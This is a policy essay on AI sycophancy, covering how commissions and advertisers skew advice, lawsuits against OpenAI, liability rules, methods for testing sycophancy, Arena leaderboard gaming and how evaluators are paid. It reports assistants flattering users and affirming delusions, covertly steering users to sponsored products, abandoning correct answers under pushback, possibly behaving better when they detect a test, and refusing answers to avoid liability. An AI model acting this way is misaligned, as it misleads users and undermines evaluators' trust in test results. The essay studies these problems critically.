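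Commissions push advisers to agree with customers as well as to favour the seller's product, because agreement helps to make the sale. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, found that life insurance agents in India overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable policies with high commissions, and also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs. When a new rule made agents disclose the commission on one product, they recommended others that paid well and had no disclosure rule. Removing commissions would not be enough to prevent bad advice if advisers sincerely believe in bad products, a possibility raised in *Costly Financial Advice*.

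*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows how strong the seller's influence could be. About 2,000 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly chosen fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a search engine that ranked the sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. With an AI assistant instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of these people noticed any steering. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered that share only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

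ChatGPT's ads currently work differently, because advertisers buy space beside the advice. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that the ads appear below answers to some users on the cheaper plans. More than 100,000 advertisers have used the platform, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. By comparison, 12 banks supplied most of the subprime deals in the SEC's sample. Unless a few advertisers account for most of the spending, none has as much power over OpenAI as those banks had over the rating agencies.

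A wary user can also protect herself from being steered toward sponsored products in an answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. In the paper's own tests, the most effective short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. Naive users don't know to make such a request, so they are the ones who end up paying for the expensive flight.

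### What a remedy would have to do

A remedy borrowed from ratings has to work without waiting for outcomes, because most AI advice is never followed by an event like a default that shows whether it was right. In Gujarat, back-checks tested auditors' pollution readings by repeating the measurements. A similar check for bias in an AI assistant is to ask it the same question several times, each time indicating a different hoped-for answer. Accuracy has to be tested separately, on questions with known answers, because companies could otherwise pass the bias check by making their assistants contradict every user.

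A remedy also has to influence companies' decisions about training and release, which rotation would not do. If every company trains on what users like, a user who has to switch assistants each year will find much the same bias in the next one. A remedy can't rely on users to complain about answers they enjoyed, either.

Subscribers mainly need protection from their own wish for approval, which they would still have if someone else paid. When an advertiser or an employer pays, the worry about rating agencies applies to assistants too, because someone other than the user may gain from a wrong answer. It then matters who can give the assistant instructions and whether the user can see those instructions.

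## Liability and duties of loyalty for AI advice

If the bakery fails, the woman who planned it loses her savings, while the company whose assistant praised the plan bears none of the loss. Liability would move some of that loss to the company and give it a financial reason to prevent bad advice. Several kinds of American law could impose such liability, and people and states have sued OpenAI under most of them. As of early December 2026, no reported ruling in those suits had addressed whether excessive agreement is unlawful.

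### The legal routes

| Route | What the person or state suing must show | Main difficulty when the harm comes from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defective design or missing warning caused an injury | An answer may count as ideas, not as a product; purely financial losses usually don't qualify |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm | Nobody knows what the user would have done otherwise |
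| Consumer protection | The company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly | The deception usually lies in advertising, not in the answers |
| Unlicensed practice | The assistant did work reserved for licensed professionals | Nobody needs a licence to comment on a bakery plan |
| Duty of loyalty | The company had to put the user's interests first and served its own | No American law clearly imposes this duty on general assistants |

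A 1991 federal appeals court ruling strongly influenced how the law distinguishes products from ideas. Two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court ruled that they could not sue the publisher under product liability law because the book's ideas were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

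The most relevant ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, in a suit against Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida. A federal judge let the family pursue product liability claims about the design of the app, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Sycophancy is hard to classify under this distinction because training makes the tendency to agree part of the system's design, but users encounter it only as expressed opinions.

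### What the suits against OpenAI allege

Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for Jacob Irwin, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic, cut its safety testing short and gave users no warning. Irwin became convinced of a theory of faster-than-light travel and spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. The group's complaint for Allan Brooks makes the same allegations in the same words. A suit filed in March 2026 for a 49-year-old woman in Pennsylvania also names Microsoft, according to *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026). All three users are adults, though much of the public debate is about children.

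California's courts have grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so an early decision there on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect many cases.

Florida's suit of June 2026 connects affirmation to revenue most directly. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI makes money "through ChatGPT affirming whatever users tell it", because longer conversations supply training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions. In the complaint's example, ChatGPT told Brooks he would need a paid plan to develop his mathematical theory, and he bought one immediately. One such sale doesn't show that OpenAI planned to sell subscriptions this way.

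In four consumer protection counts, Florida accuses OpenAI of exaggerating ChatGPT's safety and reliability, giving it false human characteristics, testing it too little and including features that promote compulsive use. None of these counts mentions sycophancy by name. Florida also alleges gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, which weakens the case for ordering changes to that model but doesn't resolve claims about past harm.

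The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 also lead with the allegation that it made false claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states share outside lawyers and their complaints share long passages, so the eight suits are not eight independent investigations.

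Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October under its consumer protection law and a law on children's online safety. It alleges that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions "to earn the trust and further engagement of its users", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Florida's complaint contains the same words. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) had predicted that others would use Florida's complaint as a model for their own. Texas also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to require an outside evaluator's approval before OpenAI releases any new model in Texas.

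When Attorney General Ken Paxton filed the Texas suit, he was running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). His allegations may still be true, but they need evidence from someone with less to gain.

The states have good reasons to rely on consumer protection law, which lets them seek very large penalties without proving that a particular answer harmed a particular person. Florida and Texas both allow up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

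But these laws mostly punish mismatches between what a company promises and what it sells. Under the Texas law, even a blog post or interview calling a technology "safe" could create liability, according to Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026). A company could remove the mismatch by no longer calling its assistant safe, without changing the assistant.

### Laws that protect children and companion users

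California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier draft would also have restricted features that encourage engagement, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that part.

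New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. Operators must tell users of any age that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours. Neither state's law prohibits an assistant from telling a user that a bad plan is good.

Licensing rules protect adults, but only in certain fields. Illinois has banned AI therapy, and a New York bill, S7263, would make companies liable for substantive chatbot advice in licensed professions, according to FeedBagel's *State Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Their Chatbots May Violate State Laws*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit that already makes a similar argument under California law. Licensing is a poor way to target sycophancy because it governs who may give advice, not whether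 the advice is right, so it could prohibit an accurate answer about depression while allowing a flattering one about a bakery.

Proposals for a duty of care mostly leave adults out too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a federal inquiry and a Senate bill that also concern children.

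The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would go further by treating AI systems as products under federal law and letting people of any age sue over defective design. The European Union's new product liability directive also treats software as a product. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and covers medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses such as the baker's savings. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so European courts may have to decide, as in the mushroom case, whether an AI's advice is a product or only information.

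### What loyalty would require

An American investment adviser must act in the client's best interest and may not put her own interest ahead of it. If she has a conflict, she must disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. A similar duty for AI companies would clearly forbid slanting advice toward an advertiser's product. It could also forbid training an assistant to agree with users in order to keep them coming back.

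The duty of loyalty would be harder to apply where the user wants praise. A user might ask for encouragement on the morning her bakery opens, and a loyal assistant could give it. But if the assistant knows of a problem with her oven, her request isn't informed consent to hiding it, because she can't consent to withholding a fact she doesn't know about.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" with duties of loyalty to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that these companies' directors also have duties to shareholders, who profit when users stay online longer. Investment firms have shareholders too, but the law still requires them to put clients first. The objection is stronger for a company that earns most of its money from engagement, since nearly every design decision would then involve a conflict between users' and shareholders'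 interests.

Some evidence suggests that such duties can work. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, near borders between American states with different rules. They found that a fiduciary duty on brokers raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. But regulators can compare annuities by their fees and returns, and they have no similar way to measure the quality of an AI assistant's advice about a quarrel.

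Courts or lawmakers would also have to decide when an assistant counts as an adviser. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled that the publisher of an investment newsletter didn't have to register as an adviser, because he gave every reader the same advice. An assistant that has information about a user's savings and plans is closer to a personal adviser than to a newsletter, though the company that provides it can argue that the user never hired it as an adviser.

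### Proving that agreement caused the harm

A court would need a way to tell whether an answer was too affirming. A December 2025 letter from a group of state Attorneys General (2025) to 13 AI companies defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. That definition is little help in court, because a single answer doesn't show whether the model was pursuing approval. Florida cites an analysis of Brooks's chat logs by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who counted agreement in 86% of the exchanges and flattery in 91%. Those figures are alarming in a conversation about an imaginary breakthrough, but a count of agreement doesn't show how often the model was wrong to agree.

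A better test is to repeat the user's question many times, changing only what she hopes to hear. To allow this test in a lawsuit about a past answer, OpenAI would have to keep the old model available, along with whatever the assistant remembered about her.

Causation is a bigger obstacle to liability. Suppose 100 people with flawed business plans consult a flattering assistant, and 75 of them go ahead and lose $50,000 each. With a neutral assistant, 60 would have gone ahead. If praise deterred nobody, it caused 15 of the 75 failures and $750,000 of losses. But for any one of the 75, the chance that praise caused the loss is only 15/75, or 20%.

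Civil courts usually require claimants to show that the alleged cause was more likely than not, so all 75 could lose. To win on these statistics alone, they would have to show that flattery more than doubled the number of people who went ahead. Even the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues fall just short. Half of the people who received approval did not apologise or admit fault, against a quarter of those who received criticism, so the chance that approval was the cause in any one such case is exactly 50%. The comparison was also with a harsh assistant rather than a neutral one.

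Courts could instead award each person 20% of her loss, or $10,000, so that the company pays exactly the $750,000 in losses it caused. Some American states do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. Courts would need a reliable estimate of the 20%, probably from a randomised experiment, which companies are much better placed than users to run.

### What companies knew

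Evidence of what OpenAI knew may be easier to find. Its staff had objected to the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release, and the company had measured how often users came back to it. The return figures show only that OpenAI knew users liked that version. The staff objections are better evidence that it knew the answers were harming them. Florida also has a lower standard to meet, since its law treats a violation as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

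Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that would help settle the matter: whether the company compared sycophantic and less sycophantic versions to see which kept more users or sold more subscriptions, who approved the release, and whether that person's pay depended on user growth. New York opened an investigation in June that may produce some answers. It involves 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026), and includes a request for documents on retention and internal model policies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

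Companies will find it harder to claim they didn't know that later models could be sycophantic. OpenAI described the problem publicly in 2025, and the attorneys general warned the other companies in their letter that sycophantic answers might break laws on warnings, defective products and deception. They also asked the companies to separate revenue decisions from safety decisions and to notify users who had received harmful answers.

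If internal tests are used as proof of knowledge, a company can avoid creating incriminating results by never testing for sycophancy. A "should have known" standard reduces this problem if courts treat the failure to run an obvious test as a fault in itself.

### Free speech, autonomy and innovation

An assistant that tells a user her plan is promising is giving an opinion. American law strongly protects opinions, so a fine for agreeing with users would probably fail in court. States have a stronger case when they sue over false advertising, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. A rule against fitting answers to the user's hopes would favour no viewpoint, but it would still regulate what assistants tell people, so companies would challenge it.

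Courts haven't settled whether an assistant's answers count as protected speech. The judge in the Character Technologies case declined to treat them as protected speech at an early stage of the case. Courts also gave rating agencies less protection when only a few investors saw a rating, and a private answer to one user has an even smaller audience.

Some adults want encouragement and know that they are getting it. Users who are ill or isolated may have good reasons to value it, and a court shouldn't decide how kind an assistant may be. This is a strong argument against regulating tone but a much weaker defence of leaving out facts, since the user didn't choose to remain ignorant of them.

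Liability could also slow useful products or ruin their makers. Character.AI, which faced several suits over harm to teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney then opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. The lawsuits may not have been the only cause, but the case suggests that liability can come too late to protect anyone, since a bankrupt company may be unable to pay its victims while others go on using its technology.

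### Refusals and disclaimers

After Dodd-Frank made rating agencies easier to sue, they gave more low ratings. Researchers still disagree about how much of this change reflected accuracy and how much was defensive caution. An AI company can protect itself from lawsuits even more easily, because its assistant can decline to answer.

Suppose a company earns one cent from each answer about a business plan, and one answer in a million leads to a $50,000 damages award against it. The expected cost is five cents an answer, so the company would save money by refusing to answer. If the average answer is worth $1 to the user, each refusal saves the company four cents and costs the user a dollar. Nobody is likely to sue over that loss, just as few investors sued over ratings that were too low.

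It is easier for a company to add a disclaimer than to have its assistant refuse to answer. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation suit over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because ChatGPT had warned the user that it could make mistakes. The ruling gives companies a reason to add warnings, whether or not users read them. But users can't learn from a warning that the assistant "can make mistakes" that those mistakes tend towards what they want to hear. New York's S7263 would partly limit the use of disclaimers as a defence, since a company could not escape liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

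### What a rule aimed at accuracy would measure

A rule that counted only harmful approval would reward an assistant for rejecting everything or refusing to answer. The invented figures below show three assistants assessing 100 sound business plans and 100 flawed ones:

| Assistant | Sound plans rejected | Flawed plans approved | Plans declined | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1 | 45 | 0 | 46 |
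| Defensive | 3 | 2 | 160 | 165 |
| Accurate | 10 | 12 | 4 | 26 |

The defensive assistant scores far better if the rule counts only approvals of flawed plans, but the accurate one scores better if every failure counts equally. The accurate assistant still does better if a wrong verdict counts five times as much as a refusal, with 114 penalty points against 185. At ten times, the defensive assistant does slightly better, with 210 against 224. Regulators would have to choose the weights by subject, and it makes sense to penalize wrong verdicts more heavily for drug doses than for bakery plans.

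The rule would also have to require measuring how much the results change when only the user's hopes change, since an assistant could have a low error rate overall and still give excited users more favourable answers. The measurements should cover the product people use, including its memory and any instructions from advertisers or employers.

Courts could then use the results without reconstructing an individual user's decision. They could presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had measured these errors and kept them below a set level. A company that had not measured them would have to prove that its assistant's answer did not depend on what the user wanted to hear.

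## Independent tests of affirmation, and who pays the tester

Courts and customers can rely on measurements of sycophancy only if testers make them honestly. A firm that an AI developer pays to test the developer's model has the same conflict of interest as an issuer-paid rating agency.

An evaluator that takes no money from developers, such as a charity, can still have this conflict. It needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and it will need permission again for the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, warns that evaluators may avoid findings that could make them lose this access.

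### How to test for sycophancy

The most direct test, described earlier, changes only what the user hopes to hear. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted between prompts that leaned in opposite directions. The shift was larger when the prompts expressed more certainty.

Suppose a tester has 100 bakery plans, and a panel of experienced bakers judges 50 of them sound and 50 flawed. She gives each plan to an assistant twice, once as an owner who longs to go ahead and once as an owner who hopes for a reason to stop:

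| What the user hopes for | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| To go ahead | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 |
| To stop | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 45 |

The assistant's approval rate differs by 25 points depending on whether the owner wants to go ahead or stop. Judged against the bakers' verdicts, the assistant is wrong about 30 plans when she wants to go ahead and 25 when she wants to stop. The tester needs to measure both the shift and the errors, because an assistant that approved everything would show no shift but would be wrong about 50 plans.

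Another method is to ask factual questions and reply "Are you sure?" to every answer, right or wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, then abandons 12 of its right answers (15%) and corrects 9 of its 20 wrong ones (45%). Its score falls to 77. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls the abandonment of right answers under challenge regressive sycophancy. On harder questions, where the assistant starts with 60 right, it would lose 9 right answers and gain 18 at the same rates, raising its score to 69. At these rates, the challenge lowers the score only if the assistant starts above 75%.

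*Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting both rates and checking this break-even point. It also found that measures that reduce caving also reduce self-correction when a model doesn't have enough space to finish its reasoning, but that self-correction is the larger effect when it does. A test that allows only very short replies may therefore make an assistant look more sycophantic than it is in normal use.

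### What a score can miss

Models sometimes change an answer just because somebody asks again, so a tester also needs a version of the conversation without the pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that some earlier studies had no such control. Its test of 11 models used nine challenges and compared the results with conversations that left the challenge out.

The wording of the challenge also matters. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a bare challenge that named no other answer changed 38.6% of usable answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% from Mistral-7B and 0.8% from Gemma-2-9B. Llama changed its answers slightly more often under this challenge than when the user stated a wrong opinion once, while the other two changed theirs less often than under any of the other three kinds of pressure. These are small, old models, but the measured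 gap between any two assistants probably depends partly on the tester's script.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that the main benchmarks each use one fixed script, with a set number of turns and kind of pushback. A developer that can choose its evaluator can therefore engage in rating shopping by choosing the script that suits its model, even if every evaluator is honest.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes the ELEPHANT benchmark as scoring whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance, or accepts her framing without question. If an assistant tells the baker that her excitement makes sense and then explains that her oven is too small, the reply would count as sycophantic on the first measure, though many people would call it tactful. An assistant that helps her plan the opening party and never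 questions the 900 loaves does more harm, but only the framing measure would clearly detect it.

Tests of opinion are even harder to interpret. If a user states a political view and the model agrees, there is no correct answer to check the response against, and the model might have given the same answer to any user. It would be sensible to publish separate figures for tone, errors and how much the user's hopes change the answer, and to base any legal rule only on the last two.

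The graders may be biased too. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, GPT-4o scores the open-ended ELEPHANT answers, and OpenAI withdrew one version of that model because it flattered users. The scores may still be right, but people should check a sample of them.

### Who tests assistants now

Developers mostly publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, as of January 2026, these often left out outside evaluators' methods and sometimes didn't name the evaluators. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts and seldom had more than a few weeks for their tests. Their funding came from philanthropy and from developers, and the specialised organisations probably employed only a few hundred people in total.

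Their work focused on weapons, hacking and deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for audits to cover emotional dependence and AI-related psychosis as well, but found that company policies only partly covered these harms and that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI left them out.

AEF-1, a new standard, forbids paying evaluators based on their results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. This removes the incentive to inflate a result to earn the fee, but an evaluator may still want to please the client in the hope of another contract.

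Sycophancy is easier to test independently than the risk of weapons development, because an evaluator can buy a subscription and ask questions like any other user. The comparison of 102 models used ordinary opening messages. A developer has much less power over an evaluator that needs no special access, though testing before release still requires the developer's cooperation.

### Arena's votes and private tests

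Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points would win about 64% of the votes between them.

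Arena's votes can't measure sycophancy, because the person who asked the question also judges the answer, and voters have sometimes favoured agreeable answers when the user was wrong. But developers care a lot about the ranking. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 on Arena under the codename "summit" before releasing it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best score, just as an issuer can collect several ratings and publish the highest.

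To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference could be chance. That is true, but chance is what makes repeated testing useful to a developer. If each score has a margin of error of 21 points, the highest score among 27 identical models will be about 21 points too high on average. A 21-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53% of head-to-head votes, but it could move a model past several others in a crowded ranking.

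LMArena estimated a smaller effect, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but elsewhere they put the gain from 20 variants at about 50. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Luck alone probably adds ten or twenty points.

LMArena also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and they disclosed this. According to LMArena, Cohere tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

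LMArena's best argument is that the effect of luck shrinks as new users vote. If a model collects as many votes after release as it had before, and the site pools them, the error from luck falls by half. But new votes don't correct for flattery. If one of 27 variants wins because it agrees with users more, new voters will probably like it for the same reason. LMArena welcomes this kind of selection. According to The Decoder, the company said it is "a positive thing" if testing before release helps developers fit their models to what millions of people prefer.

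Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results in private. Arena now marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or keep the score secret. These changes correct for much of the luck in the scores, but developers can still select models for what voters like.

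### Arena's customers

In September 2025 Arena began selling detailed analyses of its users' votes to AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web (2026) reports that annualised revenue from this service grew from $30 million in December to $100 million by June 2026. A rival, Design Arena, had reached about $60 million by July, mostly from leading AI developers, Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates.

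Arena raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. When it announced the funding, the company argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena also added an alignment ranking, which looks at whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that a task is done, but not at whether they are sycophantic.

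The developers Arena ranks are among its main customers, which makes it hard to call the company neutral. None of these sources shows that Arena has raised a customer's rank, and because the public casts the votes, crude favouritism would be harder than in a rating committee. But Arena decides how often each model appears, when to retire it and how many private tests to allow, and those rules can help large customers even if nobody changes a score.

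### Assigned testers and a pooled levy

A better system would take both the choice of evaluator and the payment out of the developer's hands. It could combine the assigning board of the Franken amendment with the pooled pay and back-checks of the Gujarat experiment:

- Every company with a widely used assistant pays a levy on its revenue to an independent board.
- Each quarter, the board draws an evaluator for each assistant by lot from a qualified list and pays a fixed fee.
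- The evaluator tests the product that people actually use, including its memory, through ordinary accounts.
- A second evaluator repeats a random fifth of the questions, and the first earns a bonus if the results match.

The levy could be tiny. A rate of 0.01% would raise about $5 million a year from OpenAI, whose annualised revenue is roughly $50 billion. If a round of tests needs 20,000 answers at 10 cents each, and five experts judge each of 1,000 plans at $30 a verdict, the round would cost $152,000. Four rounds a year would cost about $600,000.

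The bonus has to allow for chance differences between the evaluators' results. If the first evaluator asks 10,000 questions with each leaning and the second asks 2,000, their results could easily differ by 3 points even if both are honest. The board should therefore penalise only larger gaps.

Two evaluators can also agree and both be wrong, for instance because they use the same AI grader. The board could guard against this by secretly including a model with a known bias, such as one altered to approve ten extra plans in every 100 when the owner sounds hopeful. An evaluator that reported only two extra approvals per 100 would lose its bonus. Medical laboratories already undergo similar checks, in which they test samples whose contents the organisers know.

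This system would have weaknesses. Developers would lobby the board, and they could still pay for more flattering tests and advertise those. Requiring them to show the assigned result beside any other would help. Experts may also disagree about whether a bakery plan is sound, whereas the Gujarat auditors measured a physical quantity. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses levies, regulator-run pools and payment by insurers, but recommends none of them yet because the evidence is so limited. It calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

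### Who would pay under current proposals

Lawmakers have mostly left developers paying for their own assessments. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations." Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire a verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, bars auditors from accepting a job with a company while they audit it, according to CalMatters.

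An early version of SB 813 would have let courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. That seems wise as long as developers can choose their own verifiers.

The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep risk acceptably low, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives the verifier a reason to be strict, which a ban on result-based fees does not. But the bill covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously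 injures at least 50 people. These are so rare that a lax verifier could keep its licence for years.

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Does it cover sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | If the developer chooses |
| Arena | Developer, for unreleased models | AI developers and other businesses | No, it measures what voters like |
| California's SB 813 | Developer | Usually the developer | Depends on criteria not yet written |
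| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | No |
| Assigned and pooled testing | Independent board, by lot | All large developers, through a levy | Yes |

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that licensed verifiers should compete in a marketplace that AI companies join voluntarily. Competition might make verifiers cheaper and more skilled. But if developers choose among them, it also rewards leniency, as it can among rating agencies. Assigning verifiers by lot would keep several in business without making them compete for developers' approval.

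### Gaming and updates

A developer can train its model for a known test. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that this benchmark, unlike the live site, uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge. That is a fair defence of Arena, but a sycophancy test still needs new questions each time, because developers can train for fixed ones.

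If the questions stay secret, outsiders can't check them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about the risks of private evaluators, which hide some or all of their methods. The board could publish retired questions after each round, which would allow outside checks without helping developers prepare for the next one. Evaluators should also use ordinary accounts and natural wording, because a model may behave better than usual if it detects a test.

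Results also go out of date quickly. A company can change an assistant's instructions, memory or tone overnight without changing the underlying model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certificate should lapse or lose its standing after any important change. For sycophancy, a small daily test could supplement the quarterly one. With 500 questions for each leaning, the margin of error is about 6 points, small enough to detect a large jump within a day. Pooling a week of daily tests would reduce the margin to about 2 points. An annual audit could have missed the GPT-4o update of April 2025, since OpenAI withdrew it within days.

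### Would anyone act on the score?

The woman with the bakery would benefit directly only if she looked up the score and chose a less sycophantic assistant, and she might not. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the more accurate version of an assistant, and warning labels barely reduced the pull of sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Some users might even take a high sycophancy score as a sign of a friendly product.

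Businesses are more likely than individuals to read the test results, because they lose money on bad advice and some already pay for evaluations. They also provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, so a developer could lose important customers over a bad score even if few individuals saw it.

Lawmakers could make scores matter more by giving developers that score well some protection in court. But developers would then want a good score for its legal value even if nobody believed it, just as insurers want highly rated bonds because they can hold less capital against them. A score should therefore carry legal weight only if the developer can't choose or pay the evaluator that produces it.

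## Changing what AI companies earn from and train on

An outside test can show that an assistant flatters its users, but only the company that trains it can remove the cause. The company could change who controls training and releases, which answers it rewards, or who pays it. Users can also partly protect themselves by changing how they phrase their questions.

### Keeping sales staff away from analysts

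Rating agencies already have to keep sales and marketing from influencing their ratings. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to prevent this influence, and the SEC adopted a rule on it in August 2014 by three votes to two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC OKs broader conflict-of-interest rules for credit-rating firms* (2014). The SEC applies the rule to people who approve rating methods as well as to those who decide individual grades, which is sensible because one lenient method can raise hundreds of grades.

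The law firm King & Spalding describes an SEC case against Morningstar's rating business as the first under the rule. Morningstar paid $3.5 million to settle the case in 2020. Its head of business development had told analysts to find potential clients and offer them indicative ratings, according to InvestmentNews' *Morningstar to pay $3.5 million to settle SEC conflict-of-interest charges*.

Commercial pressure reached S&P's analysts despite a formal barrier. In 2017 a mortgage deal fell 0.1 percentage points short of the protection S&P required for an AAA grade. Commercial staff sent the analysts a stream of urgent emails through the compliance department, as S&P's policy required. According to the SEC's order, the analysts then examined a feature that the issuer had urged them to consider and concluded that it could make up the difference. The SEC found in 2022 that the emails had made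 the commercial staff participants in the rating. S&P paid $2.5 million, a small sum for a firm that earns billions from ratings.

The SEC only had to show that salespeople had influenced the process, not that the rating was wrong. So these cases show how agencies break the rule, but they aren't evidence that the rule makes ratings more accurate.

### The same barrier inside an AI company

An AI company's user-growth staff are like a rating agency's sales staff, and the people who choose reward signals and approve releases are like its analysts. A barrier between the two groups would have to cover data as well as emails, because training on thumbs-up ratings steers a model toward what users like even if the groups never communicate.

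The company can't simply withhold all user feedback, since a thumbs-down often points to a real fault. But it could have reviewers decide whether a model's behaviour is acceptable before they learn whether it brought users back more often. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI considered both questions together and went with the users' reactions.

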